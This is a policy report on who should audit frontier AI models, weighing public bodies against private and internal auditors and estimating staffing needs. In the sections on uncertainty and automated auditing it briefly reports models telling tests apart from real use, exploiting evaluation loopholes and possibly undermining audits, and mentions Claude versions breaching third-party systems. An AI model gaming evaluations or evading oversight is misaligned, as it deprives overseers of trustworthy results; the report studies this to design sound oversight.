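To rank the public role in each regime, the researchers looked at who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies take part in all three steps in the top four regimes, and in two steps for defence contractors. In the other four regimes, they only help to develop the standards. The researchers identified the responsible bodies with Google and ChatGPT, then established their roles from official websites, federal laws and, where necessary, press reports.

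Public bodies do the most in the three most critical industries and the least in the two least critical. The rank correlation between criticality and public involvement in the table is about 0.9, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings are identical.

The order is much less clear in the middle of the table. Online platforms and radio devices have the same score, although public bodies do far more of the auditing for platforms than for radio devices. Under the EU's rules for platforms, officials collect and judge evidence themselves, while private auditors do both for radio devices in the United States. The power grid is more critical than either but has less public auditing than platforms.

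Public attention may help explain the difference between platforms and radio devices. The researchers found about 49 million Google News results on the risks of online platforms for 2019 to 2024, but only 40,000 on the risks of radio devices. Nuclear cybersecurity and medical software also had high counts. Across all nine industries, however, the number of news results has a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the public role, so attention alone explains the pattern less well than criticality does.

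### How much depends on individual ratings

Two of the study's ratings do not follow its own cut-offs. For medical devices, the study uses an accident with dangerous goods, which the register lists with a limited impact and a likelihood of 1–5%. For online platforms, it uses public disorder, which has the same impact and likelihood. Yet the study rates the harm as high for medical devices and low for platforms. If the harm from medical devices were also rated low, their score would drop from 2.25 to 1.75, the same as platforms.

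Radio devices have about 5,000 pages of relevant standards, which makes their uncertainty medium by the cut-offs, but the study rates it as low. Changing both ratings to fit the cut-offs lowers the rank correlation from about 0.9 to 0.7.

The sensitivity rating for radio devices is also doubtful. The researchers justify it with export controls on avionics, the same reason they give for aviation, but elsewhere in the study they describe the information in these audits as less sensitive. If the rating were low, radio devices would score 1.5 and the correlation would again rise to almost 0.9. The association therefore holds under reasonable corrections, but a single rating can noticeably change its strength.

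A more basic problem is that two of the four proxies partly measure what governments have already decided. The researchers inferred the cost of verification from existing audit rules, and the sensitivity of information from existing access restrictions. A government worried about an industry may well demand invasive tests, restrict information and send its own inspectors. The industry would then score high and have a large public role in its audits for the same political reason, even if the worry were exaggerated.

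Harm to outsiders is less open to this objection because the risk register is independent of the audit rules. The harm ratings alone have a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the public role, or 0.5 using the corrected rating for medical devices. This is weaker evidence than the full score appears to provide, and with nine cases the correlation could easily be a coincidence.

History also shapes who audits. Agencies keep tasks they took on decades ago, and the necessary skills may be concentrated in one government department. The study's executive summary says criticality and market concentration "determine" how involved public bodies are, despite the study's own caveats about causation.

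### From criticality to independence

Even a perfect association would only show where governments use public auditors. The argument that they should do so for critical audits has three premises:

- Errors in critical audits cost more, and other people are less likely to notice them.
- Auditors with a conflict of interest tend to err in favour of the company.
- Public bodies and publicly appointed auditors have fewer such conflicts.

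If all three are true, there is more to gain from giving a critical audit to a public body or an auditor it appoints. A short formula shows what this gain depends on. An independent auditor is worth having if

(p − q) × (1 − d) × H > C

Here p is the probability that an auditor with a conflict of interest misses a serious fault or keeps quiet about it, and q is the same probability for an independent auditor. The variable d is the probability that somebody else discovers the fault in time, H is the harm it would otherwise cause, and C is the extra cost and delay of using the independent auditor.

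Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 20%, q is 10% and d is 50%. The independent auditor then prevents an average loss of $50,000 per audit if the harm would be $1 million, and $50 million if it would be $1 billion. If the independent auditor costs an extra $500,000, it is worth hiring only in the second case. The same conflict of interest can therefore be tolerable for a radio device and unacceptable for a nuclear plant.

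#### Are errors in critical audits costlier and harder to detect?

Errors are by definition more serious when the potential harm is greater. How hard they are to detect depends on the other three factors. If checking a claim is expensive, few people will check it again. If nobody understands the risk well, even a second expert may not recognise a mistake. If the evidence is secret, journalists, academics and competitors cannot examine it.

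The formula only counts faults that somebody discovers in time. A plane crash makes a faulty certificate obvious, but only after people have died, so aviation is not a counterexample. The premise is weakest for industries where regulators can learn from small failures before a large one happens.

Sensitivity is the factor with the weakest connection to independence. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking an audit, but it is also a reason to let fewer people see the evidence. The company's own staff already know its secrets, so an internal auditor would create no new risk of a leak. Stein and colleagues argue that a public body can be a more trustworthy custodian of information that bears on national security. This is a good reason to want auditors with security clearances, but those auditors may or may not be independent of the company.

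#### Do conflicts of interest favour the company?

Evidence from Gujarat's pollution audits and from credit ratings supports this premise. Independence probably helps more when a risk is uncertain, because ambiguous evidence leaves more room for bias. A biased auditor would be more likely to err, and the error would be harder for others to notice.

#### Are public auditors less conflicted?

A company neither selects nor pays a public body that audits it, which removes the best-documented conflict of interest. Political pressure remains, as do officials' hopes of a job in the industry and the consulting work of publicly appointed auditors. These auditors also want the public body to reappoint them. Stein and colleagues expect reappointment to reward good work, but it could equally reward telling the public body what it wants to hear.

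On balance, the premise is plausible for conflicts with the company. It is less secure when the government itself wants a particular result.

#### What the conclusion leaves out

The argument also depends on the independent auditor making fewer errors overall. An official with no conflicts can still miss a fault through inexperience. If the independent auditor in the example above missed 30% of serious faults and the conflicted specialist missed 20%, choosing the independent auditor would add $50 million in losses per audit when the harm is $1 billion. High stakes make it more important to choose the auditor with the lower error rate, whether or not that auditor is independent.

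Stein and colleagues acknowledge that public bodies may lack rare expertise and be unable to obtain it quickly. They want auditors in critical audits to have competence and access as well as independence. The argument is therefore most useful for choosing between auditors of similar skill, or for deciding where a public body should build up its skills first.

The argument also supports independence in general, and a public body is only one way to achieve it. A private auditor selected and paid by a well-designed common fund might be as free of the company's influence as one appointed by a ministry. Stein and colleagues leave some room for this, saying that their category of publicly appointed auditors could include civil society and academics.

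A simple average also seems a poor way to combine the factors. A complicated encryption method for a video game, for example, could be harmless but have secret, uncertain and hard-to-verify properties. It would score (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5, the same as nuclear cybersecurity, yet an auditor's independence would have little value because a mistake would hardly hurt anyone. Harm multiplies the importance of the other factors, so a policymaker should consider it first and the rest only if the potential harm is substantial.

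### Boeing and delegated certification

Aviation has the joint highest score and the second-largest public role, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorises some manufacturers to have their own employees check their designs on its behalf. Stein and colleagues list the oversight of these "delegated organisations" and other approved parties as one of six tasks of the FAA's certification service. They estimate that about 226 of the service's 1,354 staff work on it, assuming that staff are divided equally among the tasks.

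Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed the weaknesses of letting manufacturers' employees act for the FAA when it certifies aircraft. Boeing employees with this authority had taken part in certifying the 737 MAX, which had software that could repeatedly push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

In its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that delegation created inherent conflicts of interest. It described cases in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of problems but did not tell the agency. It also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. Congress later required the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, and made it an offence for the manufacturer's managers to interfere with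 them.

An expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the certification system was sound overall, and recommended improvements rather than blaming delegation itself. The FAA would have needed many more specialists to do all the checks itself, and commercial aviation had become very safe under the same system.

The Boeing case weakens the link between criticality and public auditing, because aviation would rank lower if delegated work counted as internal auditing. But it supports the argument that critical audits need independence, since people with a conflict of interest failed to pass on important information and the harm was enormous. The FAA managers' decisions also show that moving an audit to a public body is not enough if its leaders defer to the company.

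The same could happen in frontier AI if a government institute were formally responsible for an audit but relied on the developer's engineers for most of the evidence, or if its managers could overrule its experts.

### How critical are frontier AI audits?

In 2024, Stein and colleagues gave advanced AI a range of ratings for each factor. Harm to outsiders could be low or high, uncertainty medium or high, verification cost medium or high, and sensitivity low or high. The lowest ratings give a score of (1 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, the same as company accounts. The highest give 3.0, more than nuclear cybersecurity. This range covers all nine industries in the study, so a government could not use the score alone to decide whether to treat AI like accounting or like nuclear power. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 narrows the range.

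#### Harm to outsiders

The National Risk Register still has no score for AI. Stein and colleagues wrote that it did not yet list a relevant event but that the government planned to add one. Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the 2023 edition, as a strategic risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the register scores 95 acute risks, meaning emergencies with a beginning and an end. AI is not among them because the government treats it as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method.

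In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the science and technology department's separate AI risk register already covered them. The edition published in July did add attacks on data and water infrastructure and on police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these additions to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

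The closest substitute is the register's entry for cyber attacks in general, which are rated as having a moderate impact and a likelihood of 5–25% over two years. This would be medium harm under Stein and colleagues' cut-offs. But the entry covers all kinds of cyber attacks, with or without AI, and doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more, assuming that companies and governments carry on as usual. The survey's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Because financial losses alone could count, a high probability does not mean that the experts expected mass deaths. The events they were judging were also unprecedented, so they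 could not calibrate their estimates against past cases.

The evidence about cybersecurity is firmer. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. A company's rating of its own product is normally weak evidence, but an unfavourable rating is more believable, and this one meant OpenAI had to accept tighter restrictions on the model. But a reputation for dangerous ability can attract customers and investors, so an outside check of even this rating would be useful.

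Several incidents have affected people outside the AI companies. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* mentions the attack on Hugging Face and breaches of third parties' systems by four versions of Anthropic's Claude. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

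The PHP case also has a benign side, because finding flaws is the first step towards repairing them. None of these incidents was a catastrophe on the register's scale, but a low harm rating is no longer defensible for audits of frontier models' cybersecurity capabilities. Under Stein and colleagues' rules, a catastrophic event counts as high even if it is very unlikely, so high is the most reasonable rating for audits of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

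#### Uncertainty of risk

Stein and colleagues based their rating for uncertainty on 12 requests for AI standards under discussion in JTC 21, the European committee for AI standardisation. Finishing these standards would lower the share under development and therefore the measured uncertainty, even if nobody understood frontier models any better.

Research on the tests themselves is more informative. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary (2026) of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some find loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, repeating the test will not reveal the problem. The incidents of 2026 also surprised the companies that built the models. Uncertainty therefore remains high, and errors in these audits are probably harder to detect than in most of the nine industries.

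#### Cost of verification and sensitivity of information

Cost depends on the kind of audit. By Stein and colleagues' proxy for cost, benchmarks would count as low, tests in a stand-in environment as medium and studies of people using a model in their daily lives as high. The Hugging Face attack suggests that even a test in a supposedly closed environment can affect the real world, which makes careful testing more expensive.

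Sensitivity is the least settled factor. Stein and colleagues rated it low because in 2024 there were few legal restrictions on sharing information about AI models, though they expected more. They also noted that the results of adversarial tests could show criminals how to misuse a model, and that leaked test questions could end up in the training data of later models. Their proxy for sensitivity is how governments classify information, so it wouldn't reflect either danger until a law addressed it. Companies' own confidentiality rules are no substitute, because they may protect trade secrets or reputations as much as the public.

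#### A narrower score

If harm and uncertainty are both high, frontier AI scores between (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 and 3.0. The low end matches medical devices, and the high end is above nuclear cybersecurity. This is a judgement about audits of severe risks. Using the register's general entry for cyber attacks to measure harm would lower the minimum to 2.0. With either measure of harm, the comparison with company accounts no longer holds.

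Audits within the industry differ too much for a single score to be useful, so it is better to score each audit separately. An audit that examines a model's internals for the ability to attack power grids would score 3 for harm, uncertainty and sensitivity and 2 for verification cost, an average of 2.75. A check of whether a company has documented who is responsible for which risk might score 3 for harm and uncertainty but only 1 for the other two factors, an average of 2.0, the same as power grid cybersecurity. A benchmark of how well a released model translates restaurant menus would score close to 1, even if the first audit examined the same model.

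The biological weapons benchmark would score 3 for harm, 3 for uncertainty, 1 for verification cost and 3 for sensitivity. The average of 2.5 equals the score for nuclear cybersecurity, even though the benchmark is cheap to run. Independence matters most in choosing the questions and judging the result, because a mistake in either could go unnoticed until someone misused the model.

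## Efficiency: when the supply of auditors decides

An independent auditor is useful only if it can examine a model while the result still matters. In the second step of their procedure, Stein and colleagues therefore consider efficiency by asking who has the staff, skills and access for an audit, or who could acquire them soonest at reasonable cost. They distinguish an audit's efficiency, or how little money and time it takes, from its quality, or how accurately it assesses benefits and harms.

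Efficiency can decide the choice of auditor when an audit is of low criticality, because a biased result would do limited harm. For a critical audit, efficiency helps in choosing among the auditors that are independent enough. For example, a public body might train its own engineers or appoint a firm that already employs some.

### What favours public or private auditors

Private auditors have an advantage when many audits are needed. A government agency with 50 engineers may examine ten models a year thoroughly, but not a thousand. To grow, it usually needs a bigger budget from the legislature first. Private firms can hire as soon as clients order more audits, and new firms can enter the market.

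A concentrated market with a few large companies usually needs fewer audits than one with hundreds of small companies, so a public body is more likely to keep up. Auditors chosen by the companies also depend more on each client in a concentrated market, which is another reason to prefer public auditors.

Rare skills tend to favour private auditors, who can pay more than a government and sell the same speciality to several clients. Stein and colleagues measured rarity by salary, since employers pay more for scarce skills. They put the pay of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst at $122,000 a year, which counts as medium, while engineers who test AI models are in the high group. But if only a few hundred such engineers exist, a private auditor that hires one is usually taking that person from another employer. Higher pay then changes who can do audits without increasing the total number, at least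 until more people learn the skills.

Public attention favours public bodies as auditors, because politicians are more willing to fund an agency when voters worry about the industry it supervises. Stein and colleagues describe attention to AI risks as high, although the 6.5 million news results they found for 2019 to 2024 count as medium under their cut-offs. Attention has since grown. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that about three in four Californians in a spring survey said the government should require tests of advanced models, and that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. This attention increases demand for audits immediately, but an agency needs years to train its staff, and voters may lose interest before then.

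### Radio devices and nuclear plants

Manufacturers constantly release new phones, routers and other radio devices. In the United States, private auditors test and approve them under public supervision. Stein and colleagues estimate that this supervision takes only about eight full-time officials, seven at the Federal Communications Commission and one at the standards agency NIST, which accredits the laboratories. If every manufacturer had to wait for a government laboratory, the delays would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra independence.

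By contrast, the country has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, and their number changes slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can predict how many inspections it will need, so its slow hiring matters little. The study counts 36 full-time staff for the Commission's audits, more than four times as many as for radio devices, although there are far fewer sites to examine.

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but they release new models much more often than utilities open reactors. Each new model may also have abilities that existing tests don't cover. A public body could therefore keep track of the companies fairly easily and still fall behind on their models.

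A public body can audit a large and varied market, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medical devices. Many companies make these devices, and engineers who understand medical software are expensive, but the FDA takes part in every step of the audit. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of its staff evaluate devices. A legislature can evidently pay for public auditing on this scale if it considers the harm serious enough.

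The most efficient auditor can also change as an industry matures. In healthcare, aviation and several kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies used what they learned from their access to companies to write more standardised guidelines, which over time allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. An AI institute could likewise run a new kind of test itself for a few years, then publish the procedure and supervise others who use it. The institute would have to share what it learned, which private auditors may have no commercial reason to do.

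### How concentrated the frontier AI market is

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated a market is. Economists calculate it by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of 100 equal-sized companies scores 100. Stein and colleagues count a market as highly concentrated above 1,000 and as less concentrated than average below 500.

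They assumed that six companies develop advanced AI, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each:

2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,250 + 625 = 1,875

This is above the scores for nuclear power (1,500), aviation (1,030), radio equipment (557) and medical devices (191). The shares are invented, but they hardly affect the high rating, because any market with fewer than ten companies is highly concentrated by this standard. Nine companies of equal size would score about 1,111. If the two leaders had 40% each and the other four 5% each, the index would be 3,300.

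The index is a poor measure of how many audits are necessary, because it would be 1,875 whether each company released one model a year or ten. Concentration also predicts the public role in auditing less well than criticality does, with a rank correlation of about 0.56 compared with about 0.9 in the study's ratings of nine industries. Three of the concentration ratings don't fit the study's cut-offs. Radio devices should be medium instead of low, power grids should be low instead of medium, and the only figure given for defence contractors, 176 for computer services, would make them low instead of high. With these corrections, concentration's correlation falls to about 0.46.

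A concentrated market makes it practical to station auditors permanently inside each company. Brundage and colleagues point out that American regulators do this at the most important banks and at nuclear plants. A public body would need only 60 posts to place ten people at each of six AI companies, but doing the same for thousands of device manufacturers would be far too expensive.

### Whether independence and flexible supply conflict

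According to Stein and colleagues, the most independent auditors may be less efficient and flexible than private ones. Even a private firm loses time to paperwork if a public body has to appoint it. If this trade-off is unavoidable, a government has to accept either biased audits or late ones.

The trial in Gujarat suggests that money can remove part of the conflict. For roughly $1,300 per plant, the new rules made private auditors far more honest without the state having to build a large inspectorate. The trial shows that private auditors can become more independent without becoming state employees, though the same approach would work less smoothly for frontier models because auditing them needs much scarcer skills.

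Governments can also make public bodies more flexible by paying more. Brundage and colleagues recommend learning from hybrid organisations, such as the board that oversees American financial auditors, which combine public authority with salaries above the government's. They consider this critical to compete for talent in a lucrative industry. They propose a body that supervises private auditors, but the same pay rules could help an institute that tests models itself. Legislators would have to accept that some public auditors earn more than senior civil servants.

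Expert pools and framework contracts make it faster to appoint auditors, but they don't create more experts. Brundage and colleagues think universities are the best place to find more, because many researchers there already have the technical skills and could use the additional income. They suggest giving these researchers extra training, and giving people without accreditation limited roles in audits. Many graduate students hope to work for an AI company, so a pool of academics would need its own rules on conflicts of interest.

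Using several organisations for one audit also has drawbacks. If a university tests for biological dangers, a security firm examines the network and a public body writes the report, each may assume that another has checked an important point. Somebody has to be responsible for the whole audit, and coordinating it takes time that a single large team would spend on testing.

The private supply of auditors is less flexible in frontier AI than the general argument implies. METR, for example, has raised enough money to employ many more people than it does. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor could face liability far out of proportion to its fee, and may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. A company could, for instance, sue an auditor whose honest report caused its share price to fall. They propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, while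 ensuring that victims can still sue someone. Until auditors have such protection, the most important audits could have the fewest private auditors willing to do them.

More resources can make a single auditor more independent. In the African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that controlled at least part of their infrastructure were more independent than teams that only designed the tests, though even these more independent teams lacked the means to expand or sustain their work. The other teams needed computing power and funding that they controlled themselves, so temporary credits would not have helped them much.

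Independence and flexible supply therefore conflict mainly in the short term. A government that wants an audit next month has to use existing auditors, including some with ties to the industry. Over five years it could train people, raise salaries, sign contracts and change who pays private auditors. The short term still matters a great deal, because a model released next month could cause harm long before a new institute is ready.

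### A staffing estimate from other industries

Stein and colleagues used other industries to estimate how many people a public body would need. For each industry, they estimated how many public employees collect and judge evidence in audits and divided this number by the industry's revenue in billions of dollars. They then scaled the result to the American generative AI market, whose revenue they put at $25 billion in 2024.

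| Industry | Public auditing staff | Revenue ($ billion) | Staff per $ billion | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 184.6 | 6.54 | 160 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 0.81 | 13.58 | 340 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.92 | 720 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 0.36 | 66.67 | 1,670 |

The researchers concluded that a public body would need hundreds of full-time staff in a jurisdiction like the United States, based on industries where public bodies do most of the auditing. Where public bodies mostly supervise private auditors, the staffing rate can be much lower. For radio devices it is below one employee per billion dollars, which would mean fewer than 25 people for AI. The estimate therefore depends on how much of the auditing the public body is meant to do.

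The nuclear figure is wrong because 36 staff divided by $0.36 billion is 100 per billion dollars, not 66.67. At that rate, the AI industry would need 2,500 public auditors instead of 1,670. But only 12 of the 36 staff work on the cybersecurity programme. The others cover mock attacks on plants and whether plant workers are fit for duty. Counting only the 12 would give 33 per billion dollars, or about 830 auditors.

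The revenue figures also measure different things. Those for aviation and medical devices are sales of aircraft and devices, while those for nuclear plants and power grids are spending on cybersecurity, which is tiny compared with those industries' revenue. Dividing by electricity sales would have produced far lower rates. The AI figure covers product sales, so aviation and medical devices are the fairer comparisons.

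The staff numbers are rough too. When an agency did not publish how many employees worked on a task, the researchers usually assumed that it divided its staff evenly among its tasks. They call the whole calculation a first, simplistic estimate and acknowledge that the size of the AI industry may not match the demand for audits.

### The same estimate with revenue from 2026

Revenue from 2026 shows how serious this weakness is. In August, *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculated that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. By the end of October, Anthropic's alone had reached about $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI was presenting investors with an annualised figure of $50 billion,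 according to an October Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*.

Actual sales were lower. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* gives quarterly figures that add up to $22.4 billion for OpenAI and $33.24 billion for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reported third-quarter sales of $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic. At that rate, the two companies' combined sales would be about $108 billion over a full year.

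The table applies the study's three main rates to these figures as an illustration, not a forecast of how many people governments need. The 2024 figure covers the American market, while the others cover only two companies but include their sales abroad.

| Revenue used | $ billion | Medical-device rate | Aviation rate | Nuclear cybersecurity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American generative AI market, 2024 | 25 | 160 | 720 | 1,670 |
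| OpenAI and Anthropic, run rate at the start of 2026 | 30 | 200 | 870 | 2,000 |
| Their sales, January to September 2026 | 55.6 | 360 | 1,610 | 3,710 |
| Their third-quarter sales, times four | 108 | 710 | 3,120 | 7,200 |
| Their run rates in October 2026 | 131 | 860 | 3,790 | 8,730 |

At the medical-device rate, the same two companies would have needed 200 public auditors in January and 860 in October, but the number of models to examine did not quadruple in those ten months. According to Financial Express, usage-based fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic can earn far more from a model that auditors have already examined. Conversely, if a company halves its prices and people use its model twice as much, its revenue stays the same although more people are exposed to any fault.

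Anthropic counts the full value of certain sales through cloud providers as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. A change in accounting method could therefore also add or remove dozens of auditors on paper.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, prefers to measure AI companies by the number of tokens their models process. He stands to benefit from this measure because OpenAI sells its tokens more cheaply than its rivals do. For planning audits, token counts would have the advantage of not depending on prices, and heavier use justifies more monitoring and studies of how people use a model. But they would be little help in estimating how many new models need testing before release.

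### Counting the audits

A more direct method is to multiply the number of new models by the work needed to audit each one. The earlier estimate of about 47 to 430 person-months per model covers a full set of tests for a highly critical audit. If six developers each release four major models or updates a year, the resulting 24 audits would take about 1,130 to 10,300 person-months, the work of 94 to 860 full-time staff.

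Four releases a year is an assumption. The most active companies may well exceed it, while others may make fewer. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so two full audits in a month is a realistic workload even before counting other developers. Each additional audit per year requires about four to 36 more full-time staff.

Governance and cybersecurity audits add little to the number of staff needed. One of each per year at all six companies, without examining training data, would take two to nine full-time staff in total. Holidays, staff training and administration add more. If auditors spend nine months of the year on audits, the model tests need about 125 to 1,150 people instead of 94 to 860.

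Based on 2024 revenue, the estimate from other industries was 160 to 1,670 people. This range overlaps with the estimate from counting audits, and both suggest hundreds of staff. The agreement is weak evidence because the top of each range is about ten times the bottom. Based on revenue run rates from October 2026, the estimate from other industries starts at 860, which is the top of the estimate from counting audits.

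The methods also count different people. The industry comparison includes only public employees, while the count of audits includes everyone who does the work, whether they work for a public body, a private auditor or the AI company. If private auditors did half of the model tests, a public body would need only half of the 94 to 860 people, plus some to supervise the private auditors. Counting audits is better for planning, because a government can update the number of releases and the work per model separately as it gains experience.

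If four companies release models in the same month and each audit has to finish within that month, the auditors need 190 to 1,720 people, twice the annual average. Expert pools and private auditors are most useful then, as long as the audited companies don't choose them. A government could also ask companies to announce release dates well in advance, which costs much less than employing hundreds more experts.

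Neither method includes developing new tests. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A government that hired only enough people to run the existing tests would therefore fall further behind each year.

### What automated auditing would change

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so they can repeat the same tests whenever a company changes its system. Automating benchmarks further would save almost no labour, because they already take so little. Expert adversarial testing, drawing out hidden abilities, and studies of users and society make up around nine-tenths of the work, so any large savings would have to come from them. AI agents can try many ways to make a model misbehave and sort through the results. They are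 less able to replace studies with human participants, who need time to use the model and may behave differently from simulated people.

If automation removed 90% of the labour in all four tasks, a full audit would take about 11 to 69 person-months. The 24 audits a year would then need roughly 20 to 140 full-time staff instead of 94 to 860. Judging the results would make up more than a quarter of the work, up from about one-twentieth. That step leaves the most room for bias, so auditors would still need to be independent even though a government would need fewer of them.

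This would strengthen the case for public auditing, since a public body could more easily recruit 100 people than 800. It would have to spend more on computing power, but it can buy that faster than it can train experts. Automated tests would also make private auditors easier to supervise, because a public body could rerun a sample of their work cheaply. But cheaper tests would lead regulators and customers to ask for more of them, so total spending might not fall.

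For some claims, a company might eventually not need an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could use such proofs to certify specified properties of their systems publicly while keeping the systems secret. These proofs still require too much computing power to run at scale. Even with faster methods, somebody would have to decide which properties matter, and a proof of one property would not reveal a danger that nobody had thought to specify.

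Automation creates a new conflict of interest if the auditor's tools run on the audited company's models. The company could withdraw those models or change how they behave, and the tools might share the blind spots of the model under test. Brundage and colleagues also expect that auditors will eventually have to plan for AI systems that try to undermine audits. An auditor could reduce these risks by using models from several developers, including open models that it runs on its own computers, and by having people check a random sample of the automated judgements.

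## How public bodies, private auditors and AI laboratories measure up

Automated tools would reduce the number of people an audit needs, but someone still has to be responsible for it. That could be a public body, a publicly appointed auditor, a company-chosen auditor or the AI company's own staff. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes how Bogen's team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, and argues that each approach trades access for credibility. A company's own engineer can see almost everything but convinces few outsiders, who are more likely to believe an official with no ties to the company, even though that official may see much less.

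### Ratings of the four auditor types

Stein and colleagues give reasons why each type of auditor should do well or badly on independence, resources, competence and access. The ratings below are judgements based on those reasons and on evidence from after 2024. The resources rating covers how much an auditor has and how quickly it can get more.

| Auditor | Independence from the company | Resources | Competence | Access |
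|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | High | Low to medium | Medium | High with a legal right to evidence, otherwise medium |
| Publicly appointed auditor | Medium to high | Medium | High in its speciality | Medium |
| Company-chosen auditor | Low | Medium, possibly high in a mature market | High in its speciality | Medium, set by contract |
| Internal auditor | Low | High at large companies | High on the product, lower on its effects | High |

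#### Public bodies

A public body is highly independent of the company it audits because the company neither selects nor pays it, but the body may still depend on its government. Buck, a member of Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong, lists several outside assessments, including one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek by the American institute CAISI. DeepSeek has no power over CAISI, but the United States competes with China in AI, so readers in other countries could doubt CAISI's independence even if all its results were correct.

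Public bodies get a low to medium rating for resources because they usually can't hire quickly. The FDA's large staff for medical devices shows that they can grow if a legislature funds them, so the rating applies mainly to the first few years.

Stein and colleagues cite research finding that public bodies have historically built the skills they needed, even when they competed with private employers for talent. Specialists make up 70–90% of public auditing staff for medical devices and aviation, but only 20–40% for radio devices, where officials mostly supervise private auditors. Accounting is an exception, because private firms audit the accounts but 70–90% of the public staff who oversee them are specialists. A government that leaves AI audits to private firms may therefore need fewer staff, but they could need just as much expertise.

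An auditor's access to information depends on the law. American regulators can demand information at any time for random inspections of aircraft makers, medical device companies and nuclear plants. For power grids and company accounts, they can demand it only when they suspect a problem. Relying on voluntary access puts an AI institute in a weaker position than any of these regulators and makes it less independent.

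#### Publicly appointed auditors

A publicly appointed auditor doesn't have to please the company it audits to get its next contract, but it can have other business with that company. SecureBio, for example, works for the European AI Office and has also tested a model for OpenAI. Public appointment protects independence better if the contract bars the auditor from working for the audited company for some years before and after the appointment.

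Tendering makes these auditors slower to start, and unlike officials, they have no authority of their own to demand evidence. They may also need security clearances. An AI institute could speed up appointment by preparing a list of certified firms and fixing the fee in advance. In the Gujarat trial, researchers could assign auditors by lottery because the state already had such a list and the fee was fixed. The institute's list would be much shorter, however.

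#### Company-chosen auditors

Company-chosen auditors are the least independent of the outsiders because they hope for repeat business, but some need that business more than others. Buck writes that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" for Redwood, because it doesn't depend on them much. He is describing his own employer, and Redwood still needs an invitation to see confidential evidence. But the point is plausible, and regulators could use it by asking what share of its income and research an auditor would lose if a particular company stopped inviting it.

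Company-chosen auditors get only a medium rating for resources because skilled people are scarce. The market offers many specialities, though, and accreditation can help clients and regulators tell what each auditor is good at. Healthcare already uses accreditation this way.

#### Internal auditors

Internal auditors are under the same pressure as their colleagues to cut costs and release products. Companies still sometimes publish findings that harm their own interests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating. But these disclosures don't show that internal audits are generally independent, because outsiders can't tell how many other findings a company didn't publish.

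Resources vary widely between companies. When Stein and colleagues wrote their study, Google had close to 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 3,000. Internal auditors know the product best, but they may need outside help to judge its effects on areas such as elections or public health. Their access also depends on managers, since a department can withhold records from its own colleagues.

Relying on internal audits now could also make external audits harder later. Stein and colleagues point out that if AI companies don't have to hire external auditors, other firms have less reason to develop auditing services.

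### Who should carry out each kind of audit

The table applies the first two steps of Stein and colleagues' procedure, criticality and efficiency, to five kinds of audit. The auditors in the first four rows follow their recommendations. They make no specific recommendation in their text for audits of systemic impact, which study how people use a model and how it affects society, so the auditor in the last row is this report's judgement.

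| Audit | Criticality | Who could do it efficiently | Suitable auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Moderate: uncertain risks, but mostly ordinary documents | Compliance auditors using methods from other industries | Private auditor under public oversight |
| Security | Moderate to high: some findings would help thieves | Security firms, through inspections and simulated attacks | Private auditor, or a public body for the most sensitive defences |
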